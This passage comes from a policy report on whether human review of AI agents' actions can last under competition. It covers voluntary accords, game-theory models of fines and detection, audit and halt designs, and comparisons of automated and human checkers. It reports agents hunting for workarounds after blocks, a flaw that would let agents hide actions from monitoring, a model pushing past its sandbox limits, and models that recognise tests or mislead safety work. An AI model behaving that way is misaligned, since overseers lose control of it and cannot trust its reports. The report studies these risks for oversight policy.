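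OpenAI's stoppages lasted days or weeks, but it also accepted continuing burdens. It resumed training in October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The controls it announced in August would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. An advice-only limit would be a far greater burden. Under a strict limit, people would have to do every step that OpenAI's agents now do, and those agents already put in several times as many working days as its researchers.

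### What the companies and the government agreed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

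Later that month Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it fairly.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems designing and building their own successors without people. The speed limit comes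 closest to an advice-only limit because it would keep people involved in building AI, but it would still leave agents free to write code and run experiments.

A government can also oppose a limit. In February 2026 Anthropic was in dispute with the US defence department over Anthropic's restrictions on military use, including limits on autonomous weapons. A limit on autonomous weapons resembles an advice-only limit for a single action, because software may help choose a target but a person must decide to fire.

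Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its products or lose its government contract. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* adds that officials threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to gain more authority over its products. Google, OpenAI and xAI had won similar contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the department had other suppliers. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the same week, but it cited competition, and the pledge wasn't about weapons. The dispute suggests that a government might pass an advice-only law and still want to exempt its own armed forces.

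### Two developers and a fine

An invented example shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two developers each decide whether to keep human review of what their AI systems do. The numbers are what each choice is worth to them.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 10 each | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
| A drops review | A gets 14, B gets 4 | 8 each |

If B keeps review, A gets 10 by keeping it too and 14 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 4 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. A therefore gains 4 by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 8 each, although each would have got 10 if both had kept it.

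A penalty changes this if the developers expect it to cost more than they gain. With $q$ as the chance of detection and $F$ as the fine, both keep review when

$$q \times F > 4$$

If the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must exceed 20, which is more than a developer can earn in any cell of the table. If the chance is 5%, the fine must exceed 80, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it, so improving detection is often more practical than raising the fine.

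Accidents also work like a fine. If dropping review brings a 10% chance of an accident that costs the developer 40, the expected loss of 4 cancels the gain. But developers bear only part of the damage. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pauses and new controls cost more, but OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

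The developers could also deter each other from dropping review if they expect to compete for a long time. If A drops review and B responds by dropping it in every later round, A gains 4 once and then loses 2 a round. A does better by keeping review only if it cares about more than two later rounds, and AI companies may not expect that many. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading developers expect AI to become able to build its successors without people between 2027 and 2028, and that they think an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". If the chance of such a lead made dropping review first worth 30 instead of 14, the gain would be 20, and at a 20% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed 100 to deter it.

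At present nobody can reliably detect when a developer drops review, and no law sets a fine for doing so. Companies choose what to disclose and how to measure it. METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to check how much computing went to safety, but that check was dropped from the scope midway. Evaluators embedded in the companies would improve detection. Two American bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet members emergency powers over AI developers, but neither was law when Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

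The example treats all AI work alike, whereas the gain from dropping review is much larger in some jobs than in others.

### Four early jobs for transformative AI

Developers and governments will probably want the first transformative systems to work on cyber defence, AI development, policy advice and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The table shows how the three pressures from the start of the report apply to each area, and how easily somebody could undo a mistake there. The entries are judgements rather than measurements, because these systems don't exist yet.

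| Task | Time to decide | Volume | Pressure from rivals | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Seconds to days | High | Very strong, from attackers | Usually possible |
| AI development | Hours to months | Very high | Very strong | Easy for code, hard for a trained successor |
| Alignment research | Days to months | High | Strong, because AI development depends on it | Hard once a flawed method shapes a new model |
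| Policy advice | Days to years | Low | Usually weak | Ranges from easy to impossible |

An advice-only limit is least likely to last in **cyber defence**. Even a law that bound every honest company would not restrain attackers, who are the defenders' main rivals. Machines can also already do much of the work. Ghanem describes a 2025 successor to DARPA's 2016 hacking tournament that, like the original, banned human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those, at an average cost of $152 a task.

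An advisory system could still find flaws and draft patches, but this works only if staff install each patch before somebody exploits the flaw. In OpenAI's internal tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The public version has tighter restrictions, but if attackers get similar tools, a patch that waits over a weekend for approval may arrive too late. Disconnecting an infected computer from a network is easy to reverse, so it is an obvious action to automate.

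In **AI development**, a strict advice-only limit is already mostly gone, since agents write the code and run experiments. The pressure comes from the volume of work and from competitors, rather than from a fixed deadline that forces a company to approve an experiment within seconds.

Mistakes here can also compound. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI agent with harmful goals influences the training of its successor, which then helps to train the next model. Developers can reverse a bad code change in minutes, but they can't easily remove a goal they don't know a model has. People could keep control of a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, long after they give up control of the code. Those decisions are rare, and a day's wait adds little to a run that takes months.

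**Alignment research** looks better suited to an advice-only limit, because much of its output is ideas that researchers can read before anyone uses them. But testing an idea usually requires experiments, and a safety team that has to run them by hand will fall behind colleagues whose agents build new models. A developer might sensibly let agents run the experiments in isolation and require people to decide which results to adopt. Those people would still have difficulty telling whether the results are sound, and an agent could deliberately weaken a safety method just by making a misleading recommendation.

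**Policy advice** is where the limit is most likely to last, because legislators have to vote, ministers have to sign, and few governments would lose much by taking a day longer. A crisis is the main exception. But the limit offers less protection here than it seems to. Reid and colleagues note that software errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner and a long-range plan has no right answer to check it against. If a finance ministry follows an AI system's advice on 98 of 100 decisions and can't tell for years whether the advice was good, it has handed most of its influence to the system, even though it still signs every decision.

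### Limits that protect fewer decisions

A rule that a person must carry out every action would probably fail in three of these four jobs. Several weaker designs don't require human control of each action and are meant to keep a smaller number of human decisions meaningful.

Having people approve plans instead of individual steps saves the most time, and Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions. A plan can omit the harmful step, so the developer also needs a separate check that stops the agent when it takes a step that isn't in the plan. Plan approval also doesn't stop a rival developer from skipping approval.

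Capping the flow to reviewers prevents people from approving work they haven't read. If 50 reviewers can each examine 20 plans a day, agents may submit 1,000 plans a day and the rest must wait. *Flow-by-Flow* explains why hiring more people is a poor substitute. If reviewers have $s$ times the capacity they now need, and the load grows by a share $g$ each year, the load exceeds their capacity after

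$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, assuming the capacity stays fixed. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. In general it buys exactly the time in which the load doubles, so if AI output doubled every four months, it would buy four months.

*Flow-by-Flow* estimates that its version of a cap would typically gain three more years than adding reviewers alone, although the result depends on assumed growth rates. That version is meant for institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how many people apply. An AI company decides how many agents it runs, so it could impose a cap immediately, but doing so would slow its research while a rival's continued.

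A compulsory delay suits decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. Like Britain's four-day hold on suspicious payments, it helps only if somebody uses the time to investigate. Amdahl's law also applies, because the wait stays fixed while the rest of the work speeds up. A 14-day wait adds 14% to a 100-day project, but 70% once agents have cut the project to 20 days. Developers would then press for a shorter wait at a time when the systems they were about to release were more capable.

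With a sampled audit, people examine a random selection of actions after the fact. If they check a share $f$ of all actions and an agent does something forbidden $n$ times, the chance that they see at least one case is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Checking a random 1% of actions gives a 63% chance of catching something that happens 100 times, but only a 1% chance of catching something that happens once. An audit is therefore a good way to find out whether a developer has quietly dropped review, but it is unlikely to prevent a single catastrophe. Because the sample is random, it can also reveal harmful actions that the monitoring software didn't flag. American regulators already use hidden tests in other fields. For example, clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the regulator knows, and they face sanctions if they do badly.

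Halts that bind every developer would remove the pressure from rivals, as market-wide trading halts do. Exchanges can trigger a halt when prices fall, but AI development has no single measure like that. Pistillo and colleagues suggest tracking how long people take to deal with flagged behaviour, because a sudden increase would show that reviewers were overwhelmed. A national halt would not bind developers abroad. It would also have to cover work inside companies, since a halt on releases alone would let them keep training and using more powerful models in private.

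These designs work best together. Fines work only if violations might be detected, and random audits create that chance. A common rule makes a cap or delay easier to accept because rivals face the same limit. For most cyber defence, only plan approval and audits are fast enough. For AI development, the most promising combination is a delay before the few largest decisions, a halt that applies to everyone, and audits that check whether both are followed.

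### If software checks better than tired people

The strongest objection to requiring human review is that it may make AI less safe. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check missed 11%. At those rates, a law that replaced the automated check with human reviewers would let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands.

The figures come from commands that Anthropic planted, however. They don't show how often the check would miss harmful actions that the agent chose itself, and those may be harder for it to recognise. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference with a ratio:

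$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{esc}}}{P_{\text{emit}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{emit}}$ is how often the agent makes an error, $P_{\text{miss}}$ is how often the checker misses errors planted independently of the agent, and $P_{\text{esc}}$ is how often the agent makes an error that the checker misses. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. If the agent errs in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of planted errors, errors should escape in 0.5% of cases if the failures are independent. If they actually escape in 2%, the ratio is 4, and the checker misses 40% of the agent's own errors.

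There are good reasons to expect a ratio above 1. An agent and a checker built on the same model were trained on the same data, so the checker may miss the agent's mistakes. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

People with similar training also make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

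If the testers missed the agent's own errors as often as they missed planted ones, the automated check would have to miss the agent's errors almost eight times as often as planted ones before it did worse than the testers. So the objection is probably right for ordinary mistakes, and a rule that forbade automated checks in favour of constant human approval would do harm.

An automated check is much weaker if an agent is trying to get around it. Pistillo and colleagues note that automated blocks generally stop only one action, after which agents "can, and do, keep searching for workarounds". If each new attempt has an 11% chance of getting past the check, 20 attempts have a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Stopping the agent after three blocked attempts and calling a person would cut that to about 30%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but the example shows that a person is most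 useful for finding out why the same agent keeps hitting the limit, while software checks the thousands of individual commands.

A checker also has to see the action. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

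*Flow-by-Flow* answers the objection differently. It argues that software which can err must itself be verified, so a person who approves work because an unverified checker passed it is certifying something nobody has reviewed. This is a fair criticism of that approval, but it also applies when the checker is human, since organisations rarely verify human reviewers. Planting errors in the work would test both the software and the human reviewers.

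A fixed tool can provide an independent check on a language model without a person. For example, a firewall that blocks all internet access doesn't learn from text, so it can't share the model's blind spots, although somebody can still configure it badly. Ghanem recommends such tools and mathematical proofs for the kinds of error they cover. He reserves three jobs for people: deciding what the system is supposed to do, taking responsibility for the result, and stopping the system when every internal check may be compromised. People would have far less to do than approve each action, but their role would be more than nominal.

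### Where the history stops being a guide

Trading and fraud systems did not pursue aims of their own. When Knight Capital's software bought shares it shouldn't have, it did nothing to stop the technicians from finding the fault. The clever opponents that card issuers faced were criminals, not the fraud software.

OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of an isolated test environment, whereas a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this persistence even if the model had no lasting goal, but the difference matters little in practice to the people who supervise it.

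Testing is also less reliable than it was for a trading program. A bank could test its fraud software by running old payments through it and counting the errors, because the software had no way to behave better during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to Infobae. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

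Mistakes in the older industries mostly caused limited losses. Other firms and the public easily survived the losses at Knight and Citigroup, and exchanges cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices after the flash crash. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, or be sure of removing an agent that has spread to other companies' computers. This strengthens the case for an advice-only limit, and fear of an irreversible mistake helped keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. However, the nuclear powers gain little from launching first if the other side's submarines survive, while AI developers believe being first could be worth a great deal.

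The older industries could also learn from their mistakes quickly. Knight's error was obvious within minutes, and a card issuer usually hears about a mistake from the customer within weeks. Companies could try a threshold, count the complaints and adjust the threshold. But a flaw in an alignment method may not show until a later model acts on it, and by then the first model may have written much of the later model's training code.
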